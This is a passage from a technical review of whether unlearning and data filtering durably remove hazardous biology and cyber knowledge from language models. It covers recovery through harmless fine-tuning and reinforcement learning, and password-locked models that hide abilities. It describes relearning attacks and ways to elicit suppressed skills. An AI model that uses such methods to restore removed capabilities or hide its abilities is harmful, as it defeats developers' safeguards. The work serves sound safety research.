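The same-form data restored more names than the same-topic data with all three unlearning methods tested: gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB (a method that alternates between forgetting and retaining). After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-form data restored names within a few steps of further training, while the same-topic data restored none, however long the training lasted. This is surprising because the same-topic questions contain the missing names. For example, training on "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City" did not help the model name an author born in Kuwait City.

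The gradients may explain why. A gradient is the direction in which training on a text would move the model's weights. The gradient from the same-form data was much closer in direction to the gradient from the removed questions than the gradient from the same-topic data was. Training on a harmless question of the same form therefore moves the model almost as training on a removed question would.

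Yoon and colleagues also divided each answer into a template ("The full name of the fictitious author born in … is") and a keyword, the name. As unlearning went on, the model's loss on the template grew faster than its loss on the name. Unlearning mostly damaged the model's ability to produce the sentence leading up to the name, and training on similar sentences restored that ability. The template therefore corresponds to the shared block in the inhibitor hypothesis.

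The proposed remedy, syntactic diversification, uses GPT-4o to rephrase the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. Because the rephrased questions don't share a single template, unlearning has to suppress the names themselves. After 50 steps of unlearning on these questions, training on the same-form data no longer restored any names. Unlearning also needed fewer steps, so it did less damage. For the authors the model was supposed to remember, three quality measures averaged 0.31 with rephrasing and 0.16 without.

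TOFU is an easy case for this explanation because its questions are unusually uniform and the model learned the facts by fine-tuning. The evidence from BLUR is weaker because the three WMDP tiers have similarities of 0.22, 0.21 and 0.18 to the removed material, and differences that small cannot explain much.

It is also unclear what the equivalent of sentence form would be for a skill. Exploit code, vulnerability reports and terminal sessions do not share a template, but each resembles something a research assistant produces in its normal work. Nobody seems to have tested whether form matters for skills too. If it does, transcripts of harmless debugging might restore some ability to attack software, and a developer who screened the training data by topic would not notice.

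### A kernel account

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation that allows both topic and form to matter. It uses a kernel, which measures how much a training step on one text changes the model's predictions on another. The kernel is large when two texts have similar gradients, so the gradient comparison by Yoon and colleagues roughly measures it.

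Suppose that S is the probability that a model's answer does not express the removed knowledge. Unlearning raises S, and relearning lowers it. At each point in an answer, the new training data changes S in proportion to

s(1 − s) × (a − b)ᵀ K p

Here, s is the probability that the rest of the answer hides the knowledge. The model's predictions for the next token are a in answers that hide the knowledge and b in answers that express it. K is the kernel, and p describes the next tokens in the new training data. If the new data is more strongly connected to b than to a, the product is negative, so S falls and the knowledge returns.

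In this formula, p does not need to contain the removed facts. Unlearning can make answers that express the knowledge very rare without changing b, so the new data can still connect to b. The factor s(1 − s) is close to zero when the knowledge is almost always hidden, so deeply suppressed knowledge should return slowly at first and then faster.

The full equation has another term, the rebound force, which depends on the model's current state and tends to reverse earlier fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues predict that this force is stronger when the earlier training data was narrow. In their tests on safety training, models trained on uniform refusals lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later data was ordinary instructions. This fits the success of rephrasing the forget questions, which also makes the training data more varied.

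Huang and colleagues did not run any unlearning experiments, and they state two limits on how far the account applies to unlearning:

- It covers methods that change the probabilities of tokens, such as gradient ascent and NPO, followed by ordinary fine-tuning. It does not cover methods such as RMU that work on the model's internal representations.
- It covers knowledge that the model acquired by fine-tuning. The theory assumes that the kernel stays fairly stable, which does not hold during pretraining.

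WMDP tests knowledge from pretraining, so strictly speaking the account does not explain the WMDP results. It also would not cover most of what a developer wants to remove from a research assistant, because models learn much of their persuasion, cyber and strategic skills in pretraining. The paper leaves reward-based training to later work.

In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied this recovery in two-layer networks small enough to interpret directly. The networks detect whether any of several logical clauses is true, and each clause stands for a concept. The researchers removed one clause and continued training only on the others. The missing clause returned in 46% of runs after removal by gradient ascent, and in 83% after removal by a method that subtracts the weight changes associated with the clause.

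They then compared how the weights moved during this training with how they had moved during the removal. Between 96% and 100% of the movement was along the same line, whereas random drift would give about 42% for a clause with four variables. The training was therefore reversing the removal, although it contained no examples of the missing clause. When they instead trained a new network to imitate the old one on the other clauses, training on those clauses never restored the missing one.

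*When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) applies a kernel analysis to knowledge-graph embeddings, which store facts as links between people, places and things. It compares the unlearned model with one retrained without the removed facts, and gives both the same further training. Even the retrained model recovered some of the facts, because some of the return in a dense network of related facts is ordinary inference. Most of the language-model experiments lack this control, so they can't measure how much of the return is inference.

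### Six checkpoints and school mathematics

School mathematics is further from biology than web text is, and closer to what a research assistant might practise. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used NPO or RMU to make Zephyr-7B unlearn the hazardous knowledge covered by WMDP. They then fine-tuned the models on either GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or AGNews, a set of news articles. The hazardous knowledge returned in every case. RMU suppressed it more than NPO at first, but it returned faster.

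Invariant unlearning (ILU) is a proposed remedy. It adds a penalty to the unlearning objective that grows with how much training on a sample fine-tuning dataset would still change the model. The aim is a model that later training changes little. Across six fine-tuning tasks, ILU was reportedly 23% more robust on average than RMU alone.

In August 2026, a researcher trained six published checkpoints of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. Each checkpoint had unlearned WMDP biology by a different method. One of the methods, IDK-AP, trains a model to reply that it doesn't know. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology.

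| Method | WMDP biology | Recovery fraction | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 → 69.5 | 0.92 | 62.5 → 59.2 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 → 57.8 | 0.61 | 65.3 → 59.4 |
| GradDiff (gradient difference) | 26.4 → 54.1 | 0.59 | 24.9 → 54.7 |
| NPO | 26.8 → 49.3 | 0.48 | 54.6 → 52.8 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 → 44.3 | 0.37 | 54.7 → 57.1 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 → 40.4 | 0.14 | 47.3 → 41.1 |

In the most striking result, training that had nothing to do with biology restored 41.4 of the 45.1 points the RMU model had lost. Its MMLU score fell slightly at the same time, so the gain does not come from a general improvement.

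Similar sentence form does not easily explain this, because a word problem about apples is worded very differently from a question about viruses. But Yoon and colleagues did not include RMU in their TOFU tests, and RMU may be fragile. If it works through neurons that add noise, like those Shone and Dunlap found, even training on mathematics could weaken those neurons.

ILU reduced the recovery considerably but did not prevent it. The comparison may also overstate ILU's benefit, because Wang and colleagues use GSM8K as the sample dataset for their penalty. If the published checkpoints were made that way, this experiment tested them on the same dataset used to compute the penalty.

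The GradDiff row is hard to interpret because the method had broken the model. The model's MMLU score had fallen to 24.9%, which is what guessing would give. Fine-tuning more than doubled that score, so the gain on biology might be part of a general recovery.

The NPO and NPO-ILU models wrote incoherent text whatever the researcher asked them. The test only checks which of the four options the model assigns the highest probability, without requiring it to write anything. Their higher scores are some evidence that information about biology was still in the weights, but the models could not give anyone hazardous advice while their output was incoherent.

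IDK-AP seems to have been best at keeping the removed knowledge from returning. But its MMLU score was already low and fell further, so general damage may be masking some of what the model still knows. The result might also depend on the new training data. Yoon and colleagues found that refusal training was easier to undo than unlearning when the new data had the same form as the removed questions. A model trained to give a fixed reply such as "I don't know" may therefore keep giving it after further training on mathematics, but stop after training on harmless biology questions.

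### Whether test scores overstate recovery

A model can choose the right option without being able to explain it. The researcher who ran the GSM8K experiment checked for this by reading what the models wrote, but did the main check after a different intervention, which removed one direction from the model's activations without any training. This restored 57% of the lost score for RMU and 61% for ILU-RMU.

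Among the answers that changed, the explanation supported the correct choice in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the answer, made no sense or otherwise failed to support it. A smaller check after the GSM8K training found a similar pattern, but the researcher knew which model had produced each answer.

Even if the 40% also held after fine-tuning, cutting RMU's gain from 41.4 points to about 17, and its recovery fraction from 0.92 to 0.37, would be too severe a correction. The RMU model's explanations were sound in only 63% of cases even when it had answered correctly both before and after the intervention. Many of the bad explanations therefore come from lasting damage to the model, and the newly correct answers are only somewhat worse than its other correct answers. Both percentages are imprecise because the samples were small.

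Hu and colleagues had found a larger gap between multiple-choice and written recovery in their own test of RMU on Zephyr-7B. Training on harmless text raised the multiple-choice score from 30.9% to 48.1%, compared with 51.8% for the original model, a recovery fraction of 0.83. The grade for written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, compared with 5.92 originally, a recovery fraction of 0.09. Most of the written answers still repeated a single token.

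However, the model still had the knowledge. Hu and colleagues zeroed the weights of the layer that RMU had corrupted, then repeated the training on harmless text. The grade for written answers rose to 4.84, a recovery fraction of 0.73. This attack requires knowing which layer to reset, so a developer is unlikely to do it by accident. Longer or more varied training might repair the layer gradually, but none of these experiments ran long enough to test that.

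The objection is therefore strongest for RMU. Written answers did recover in models unlearned with gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, even if GPT-4 graded them generously. A better test for a research assistant would be whether it can carry out a task such as exploiting a flaw in a real program, which requires more than choosing a correct option or writing a fluent paragraph.

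## Filtering the training data and other removals that last longer

Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns from it, whereas unlearning tries to remove knowledge the model already has. A substitute for filtering that takes less compute is to unlearn first and then train a fresh or partly reset copy on the unlearned model's outputs. Both kinds of model need more additional training to learn the removed subject than ordinary unlearned models do, but they can still learn it from material that teaches it.

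### Why a retrained model behaves differently

A small image classifier, unlike a large language model, takes little enough compute to retrain as a control. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained one on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, and then made it unlearn 500 pictures of aeroplanes. For the control, they trained a second classifier from scratch without those 500 pictures.

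They chose unusual pictures because a classifier recognizes a typical aeroplane whether or not it has seen that particular picture, so typical pictures cannot show whether unlearning worked. On the unusual pictures, the control was right a little less than half the time. Several unlearning methods brought the original classifier down to about the same level, so by that measure they succeeded.

The researchers then fine-tuned the classifiers on the retain set alone. Accuracy on the removed pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100% in classifiers unlearned with the weaker methods, but stayed at about 50% in the control. The control also trained on the retain set's other aeroplanes, so the unlearned classifiers must still have held information about the removed pictures. Even TAR added no protection when the researchers applied it as a second stage.

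Recovery was somewhat weaker when pictures the classifier had never seen replaced the retain set. If language models behave the same way, a developer who mixes old pretraining text into later training may restore more of the removed skills than one who uses only new text.

Siddiqui and colleagues explain the difference by how far unlearning moves the weights. They measured

d = ‖θ_U − θ_P‖

where θ_P stands for the weights of the original model and θ_U for its weights after unlearning. The methods that failed had small values of d. The researchers also blended the two sets of weights in different proportions and tested each blend. Between the original classifier and the control, accuracy collapsed partway. Between the original and a classifier unlearned with SCRUB, one of the weak methods, it did not. SCRUB had left the classifier close to where it started, and a little ordinary training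 could carry it back.

Their remedies move the weights further from their original values. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then repairs the damage by training on the retain set. Weight Dist Reg directly rewards distance from the original weights. Both resisted relearning much better than earlier methods, but the most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures.

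Distance between weights is only a rough guide, since two networks with very different weights can compute the same thing. The experiment is also about memorized pictures, which are more like isolated facts than skills. But it does show that a model can behave like the control on the removed material and still respond quite differently to further training.

### Deep Ignorance

For a language model, filtering the training data is the counterpart of retraining from scratch. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. The last 50 billion tokens were used for annealing, a late stage of pretraining that uses more instructive and specialized text.

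To build the filter, they had a language model list key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Documents with fewer than two of these terms were kept. A small classifier then screened the full text of the rest to determine which to drop. The strongest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more terms, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

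A model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions just by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that scores each answer without showing the model the other options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version.

O'Brien and colleagues found no apparent loss of ability outside biology when they tested the models on MMLU without its biology subjects, everyday physical reasoning and reading comprehension. But these were weak models, trained only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP biology, and they concede that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss. It is still unknown whether a strong research assistant would keep all its other abilities.

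In the main test of durability, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the removed subject itself, going through the WMDP forget set twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. Throughout, the filtered models regained less of the removed knowledge than models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that redirects a model's activations on harmful text. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The often-quoted figures of 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens mark where the test ended, so they don't show when, or whether, the filtering would fail with more training.

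Fine-tuning on harmless text is closer to what a developer would do. After equally long training on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the filtered models showed no more knowledge of biological threats than before, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Doshi and Stickland's unlearned models regained nearly everything they had lost after training on ordinary web text. The WikiText result is the best evidence that filtering prevents relearning from harmless data. Filtering does this because it leaves little hidden knowledge in the model for such data to restore.

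The filtered models could still use information given in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with the abstracts defeated every defence the researchers tried. An assistant that searches the literature could likewise find information that its developer had filtered out.

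They also tried teaching the models false biology during annealing, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This brought no clear benefit over filtering, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. One suspected reason is that text resembling real biology taught the models to guess better.

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues dispute how much of the resistance comes from missing information. In short attacks on the published Deep Ignorance models, they could make the filtered model's advantage disappear or reverse without changing what either model knew. Their runs lasted 293 updates, far fewer than the original 10,000 steps, and did not test harmless data. Still, slow recovery is weaker evidence of missing knowledge than it seems, and a developer shouldn't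 treat it as a guarantee.

How well filtering works also depends on what is removed. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text, and their models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. Known software vulnerabilities fit that description fairly well, and the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a far larger model from 2026, left cyber material out of its training. Filtering looks much less suited to persuasion and strategic skill, because people argue and plan in almost every kind of text.

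### Training a fresh copy on the outputs

Filtering requires a developer to choose the subject before pretraining, or to start again. A developer can remove a subject later through distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) first used distillation to separate how a model behaves from what its weights contain.

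One experiment used two small models, one trained on English and Korean and the other on English alone. The English-only model then served as the teacher for two students, the bilingual model and an untrained model with random weights. Both students were trained until their outputs on English and Korean text closely matched the teacher's.

All three models then trained on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual student learned it quickly, while the fresh student took about as long as the English-only teacher. A second experiment, which kept addition and subtraction but removed multiplication and division, had the same outcome. So even when a model was trained to perfectly imitate one that lacked an ability, its original ability remained easy to recover. The arithmetic result is especially useful here because multiplication is a skill, though much simpler than finding a flaw in a program.

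A fresh student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so if those show no Korean, training doesn't push its weights towards Korean. The bilingual model's weights already support Korean, and it can match the teacher just by blocking the language. Kodama and colleagues saw the same contrast in their tiny logical networks.

In practice, developers do not have an ideal teacher, so Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a model and then distilled it into a fresh one. Some students resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data, but the result depended on the teacher. On arithmetic, unlearning with MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its guesses evenly on the forget set, left the teacher with 80% accuracy on the retained operations and 1.3% on the removed ones. RMU left its teacher with 62% and 6.8%, and its student resisted relearning less well.

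Training a fresh copy of a large model is expensive. A cheaper method called UNDO damages the unlearned model only partly, then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets the strength of the noise and α sets how much of the unlearned model to replace. When α is 0, the model is unchanged. When α and β are both 1, it is completely reset. More damage takes longer to repair but leaves less of the old ability behind. Weight Distortion follows much the same recipe of damage and repair, and the two groups arrived at it from different directions.

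Lee and colleagues measured robustness as

R = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is each model's performance on the removed task after relearning. R is 0 if UNDO adds nothing to unlearning and 1 if it matches filtering. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched filtering with 60–80% of the computation, and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. The right amount of damage varied by task. For Korean, an α of 0.2 already helped noticeably, but arithmetic needed at least 0.55. A developer would have to find the setting for cyber skill by experiment.

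UNDO's advantage was smaller in a more realistic test. On Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, it slowed the return of WMDP's biology and cyber knowledge but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average. Other methods reached a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues blame this result on the short repair stage, which used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original pretraining. They may be right, but nobody has shown that a longer repair would solve the problem in a large model. For a developer who already plans to distil a large assistant into a smaller one, unlearning beforehand would add little extra work.

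### Filtering smaller pieces and suppressing them early

A filter that drops whole documents will either lose useful text or let unwanted passages through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. One version leaves the unwanted tokens in the model's input but doesn't train it to predict them. The stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder. The researchers filtered out medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while keeping biology, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

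For the largest model, the stricter version made learning medicine from the pretraining data about 7,000 times less efficient, meaning that an unfiltered model could have predicted medical text equally well with about 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering made it about 30 times less efficient. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology, but their abilities far from medicine did not noticeably suffer.

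The protection against fine-tuning was much smaller than the factor of 7,000. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, the strictly filtered model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, and the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many. With every filter, larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to catch up, so a much larger assistant might catch up with relatively little training.

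Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions on a subject filtered out of its training data. After the same refusal training, the model with strict token filtering refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer could therefore combine token filtering with refusal training, so the assistant declines instead of inventing an answer.

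*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then interrupted pretraining every 50 steps for one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed text. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be trained on to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. The table gives the amounts in millions of tokens.

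| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression multiplied the training needed to restore the removed skill by about 20 and had little effect on general text. Performance on biology questions fell somewhat more than with filtering alone. Unlike the benefit of RMU, the benefit of suppression grew with model size. Nobody has tested whether it keeps growing in models hundreds of times larger.

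The absolute amounts are small. The largest filtered model caught up after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted training on up to 305 million. The two tests measure different things. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by learning its vocabulary and style, but answering a WMDP question usually requires knowing a particular fact. The unfiltered models in the table were also small and probably knew little medicine, which made them easy to match. Glarou and Jaggi also used the learning rate that worked fastest for each attack. Their result suggests that a single number of tokens can't describe how long a removal lasts.

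### The size of the tests

O'Brien and colleagues call 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning "not a very large amount". They expect good training data to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power, since WMDP and its datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. A research laboratory would not face that obstacle if its normal work kept producing relevant material.

Token counts for the post-training of research assistants are hard to find. The closest available comparison is the annealing stage of the Deep Ignorance models, which used 50 billion tokens. The fine-tuning attack on those models used 0.6% as many tokens, or 0.06% of the 550 billion in their full training. Glarou and Jaggi's longest attacks used 0.08% as many tokens as pretraining, and Lee and colleagues stopped at 500 steps. All of these tests are short compared with a substantial new stage of training.

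The main attacks in Deep Ignorance were also far more concentrated than ordinary further training, since every document came from the removed subject. A later run of 50 billion tokens would contain as much biothreat text as the attack if only 0.6% of it covered that subject. That share may be unrealistically high for an assistant working on materials science, but the share of text relevant to cyber skill could easily be higher for one that writes and debugs software all day. Even with the same amount of relevant text, the later run might restore less skill, because spreading the material through other text could slow learning.

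Token counts also say little about reinforcement learning, which can teach a skill without any text that describes it.

### Learning the skill afresh

Filtering leaves the model's ability to learn intact. A model trained without any text about a virus can still read English, has learned some chemistry and can follow an argument, so it can learn about the virus quickly from a new paper. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, even the model trained without multiplication learned it when trained further, though more slowly than a model with the skill hidden in its weights. Suppressing a skill during pretraining can make a model learn it even more slowly, but the model still learns it with enough training.

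How long each removal lasts therefore depends on the kind of training that follows. A filtered model may stay ignorant indefinitely if it is trained further on harmless text unrelated to the removed subject, and the WikiText result supports this for 10,000 steps. A skill is harder to keep out than an arbitrary fact, because a model can assemble it from abilities that the filter was meant to keep. For example, an assistant that can read code, predict what it will do and test its predictions already has much of what it needs to find a security flaw.

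## Reinforcement learning on research tasks

In the experiments on harmless data, a researcher chose the texts for further training. In reinforcement learning, the model instead trains on its own scored attempts. This can bring back a removed skill by rewarding attempts that use it. Updates from other attempts might also weaken whatever was suppressing the skill.

### Research plans scored by rubric

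Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained language models to write research plans. For each published paper in their source set, a language model described the problem the researchers had faced and wrote a rubric of ten things a valid plan would have to include. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning, and the team built similar sets for medicine and for recent preprints in eight quantitative subjects. One goal is to find a method for improving the documentation that language models read before they use a software tool. Its rubric requires the method to run without human intervention and to determine when to stop revising.

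The model in training sees only the goal. The grader is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and it also sees the rubric. It counts an item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan breaks none of seven general guidelines, which cover faults such as vagueness and overlooked flaws. The reward is

reward = (satisfied items) / (all items) − penalty

where the penalty is 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or lacks the required markers, and 0 otherwise.

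Experts compared plans for 100 machine-learning goals and preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their judgements. The training also helped in other fields. A model trained only on medical goals scored 15% higher on machine-learning goals than the untrained model. Nobody had removed a skill from these models, but the result shows that RL in one field can strengthen an ability in another. Goel and colleagues suggest that their training may bring out planning ability that the model already had. Planning an experiment overlaps with strategic skill because both involve anticipating what could go wrong, but an experiment rarely involves an opponent.

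This grader only reads plans, so it never rewards a working attack. In training on code, by contrast, a program can run each attempt and score the result. This can reward cyber skill directly if the task involves security, or by accident if an attempt exploits a flaw in the tests.

### How a group of attempts changes the model

Goel and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. They used groups of 8. Zhao and colleagues, who used GRPO to make models unlearn algorithms, define the advantage of attempt j as

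A_j = (r_j − r̄) / (σ + ε)

Here r_j is the attempt's reward, r̄ is the mean reward of its group, σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Leaving out some safeguards against large steps, training moves the weights in the direction

Σ A_j ∇ log π(y_j)

where π(y_j) is the probability that the model gives to attempt y_j, and ∇ log π(y_j) is the change in the weights that would raise that probability fastest. Attempts that beat their group's mean become more likely, and attempts below it become less likely.

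If each attempt gets a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, the successful attempt has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. Training on this group therefore shifts the model strongly towards the successful attempt. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group.

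Zhao and colleagues wanted to reward responses that did not reveal a chosen algorithm, but at first the models nearly always revealed it, so GRPO provided little training signal. They had to fine-tune the models on example refusals before starting RL. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) describes a similar shortage of signal in PURGE, another unlearning method that uses RL with a pass-or-fail reward.

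RL can restore a removed skill only if some attempts succeed by using it. Let p be the chance that one attempt does so, and assume that nothing else earns a reward. The share of 16-attempt groups with at least one success is then 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of 16 with a success | Number in 100,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 14.9% | 14,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 1,600 |
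| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 160 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 1 or 2 |

If the model succeeds in 1 in 1,000 attempts, about 1,600 of 100,000 groups contain a success, and training on each of them makes later successes more likely. Once the success rate reaches 1 in 100, about 15% of groups contain a success and the skill can grow quickly. At 1 in a million, only one or two groups in 100,000 contain a success, so the skill may never start growing. Shorter training would also give the skill fewer chances to grow. One pass through 6,872 goals in groups of 8 would produce about 55 groups with a success at a rate of 1 in 1,000, and probably none at 1 in a million.

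A developer would therefore want to know the starting rate, which is hard to measure when it is low. Zhao and colleagues gave their small unlearned models 128 trials per removed algorithm. Without hints, one model solved the programming tasks for Floyd–Warshall, a method for finding shortest routes through a network, in 0.8% of trials. At that rate, about 12% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success. The same model had no successes for many other algorithms, but that doesn't prove those skills were too rare to return, because a model with a 1% success rate still has a 28% chance of failing all 128 trials.

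The starting rate also depends on what the model can read. When the prompt contained a step-by-step description of Floyd–Warshall, the success rate rose from 0.8% to 93.8%. If an assistant finds such a description in the literature during training, RL no longer depends on the model succeeding by chance, although the model might learn only to follow the description and not to work without it.

If two plans both fail to solve the problem but score 0.3 and 0.4 on a rubric, GRPO still reinforces the better one. A skill could therefore grow through a series of small improvements, without any attempt succeeding completely. Fractional scores also rarely tie within a group, so nearly every group changes the model.

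### Recovery without a rewarded success

When every attempt in a group fails at a task, the model does not change, but the assistant also trains on tasks it can solve. Training on those tasks changes weights that all its abilities share. The GSM8K experiment showed that ordinary fine-tuning on an unrelated subject can undo much of a removal.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) gives another reason to expect that changing the weights matters. Gradient ascent lowered the forget-set score of Yi-6B, an open model, from 78.90 to 0. Special prompts, jailbreaks and storing the weights at lower precision did not bring the knowledge back, but retraining raised the score to 78.21, a recovery fraction of 0.99. So a developer who cannot prompt a model into showing a removed skill still doesn't know whether further training would restore it.

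RL might weaken a block because the block interferes with permitted work. RMU, for example, also damaged the general knowledge of computer security that helps an assistant write secure code. If a small change to the weights loosens the block and improves the code, the resulting code earns higher scores and RL reinforces the change. The ability to attack software might then return, even though the developer was rewarding secure programming.

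However, RL trains a model only on text it writes itself. If a model has stopped writing sentences like those that restored the names in Yoon and colleagues' work, it would not practise them in RL unless it produced some by chance. The fine-tuning results could therefore overstate how much RL would restore after unlearning that suppresses particular wording.

### Password-locked models

The best direct evidence that RL can recover a hidden ability comes from older and smaller models. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to answer well when the prompt contained a certain sentence, the password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. Adding the password restored the full ability, so the researchers knew how much there was to recover. The tasks included writing code, solving maths problems and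 explaining faults in code. The hidden abilities came from 7-billion-parameter models, and the weak model was usually Pythia-1B.

The researchers then tried to recover the abilities without the password, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They used two simple RL methods:

- Expert iteration generated 640 attempts in each round, kept the best 64 and fine-tuned the model on them, for 50 rounds.
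- Iterated DPO generated two attempts at each of 1,100 problems and trained the model to prefer the better one, for 12 rounds. It skipped pairs with equal scores.

They also tried PPO, a standard RL algorithm, but had difficulty getting it to work.

Expert iteration and iterated DPO both recovered most of the hidden ability in writing code and explaining faults. They did worse on mathematics because the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which rarely solves such problems, and so seldom produced a correct answer to reinforce. When the locked model imitated random text, RL generally could not find the hidden ability. As in the worked example, the rate of early successes largely determined whether RL could begin to recover the ability.

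Supervised fine-tuning can supply those early successes. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training first on a few mediocre answers often let RL reach high accuracy in fewer steps. Developers commonly fine-tune a model on examples before RL. If those examples include even mediocre demonstrations of a removed skill, they could raise the model's success rate enough for RL to restore the skill.

A few results suggest that locked models can also regain some skill without any good examples. Fine-tuning them on the weak model's own answers slightly raised accuracy in two of four tasks. One model that imitated random text also scored above chance after one round of DPO. These effects were small, and the researchers doubt that they explain the main RL results, since RL also worked where the effects were absent.

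Greenblatt and colleagues found that recovery spread across domains when they trained models on demonstrations. Training on 512 good answers from one area of mathematics unlocked the other areas about as well as training on examples from all of them. Recovery also spread between mathematics and code in a model locked on both, and often between subjects even when each had its own password. The amount of recovery varied more on MMLU. The researchers did not repeat these tests with RL, so the results don't show whether rewards for harmless programming would unlock an ability to attack software.

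A password lock is probably easier to undo than a good removal, because it leaves the skill intact and adds a rule about when to show it. In a toy experiment, tiny models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as tiny models that acquired it by fine-tuning. The weak model had also learned from the strong model's answers, so it made recognizable attempts at the tasks, which a model that had unlearned them might not do. The reward was also for the hidden skill itself, whereas research training would often reward a removed skill only by accident.

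*Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions later analyses suggesting that RL may mostly make a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, without creating new abilities. If so, RL would be much more likely to restore a suppressed skill than to produce one the model never learned because its training data was filtered. This difference shrinks when the model can build the missing skill from abilities it still has.

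### Whether RL changes a model less

Other experiments suggest that RL disturbs a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, so a removed skill might be more likely to stay removed under RL. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on mathematics, chemistry and tool use with a 3-billion-parameter model, and on a simulated robot. They trained dozens of versions and tested them on both the new task and unrelated ones. The RL models' earlier abilities stayed nearly the same as they improved at the new task, while supervised models that reached the same level on it lost much more.

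The best predictor of this loss was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model before and after training, measured on the new task:

KL(π₀‖π) = average of log(π₀(y) / π(y)) over answers y from the original model

Here π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities that the original and trained models assign to an answer y. The divergence is small when the trained model still assigns about the same probability to the original model's answers. In a toy image task, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much models forgot, and in the language models it explained 71%. RL keeps the divergence small because it reinforces answers that the model already gives fairly often, while supervised fine-tuning may pull the model towards answers it would rarely give.

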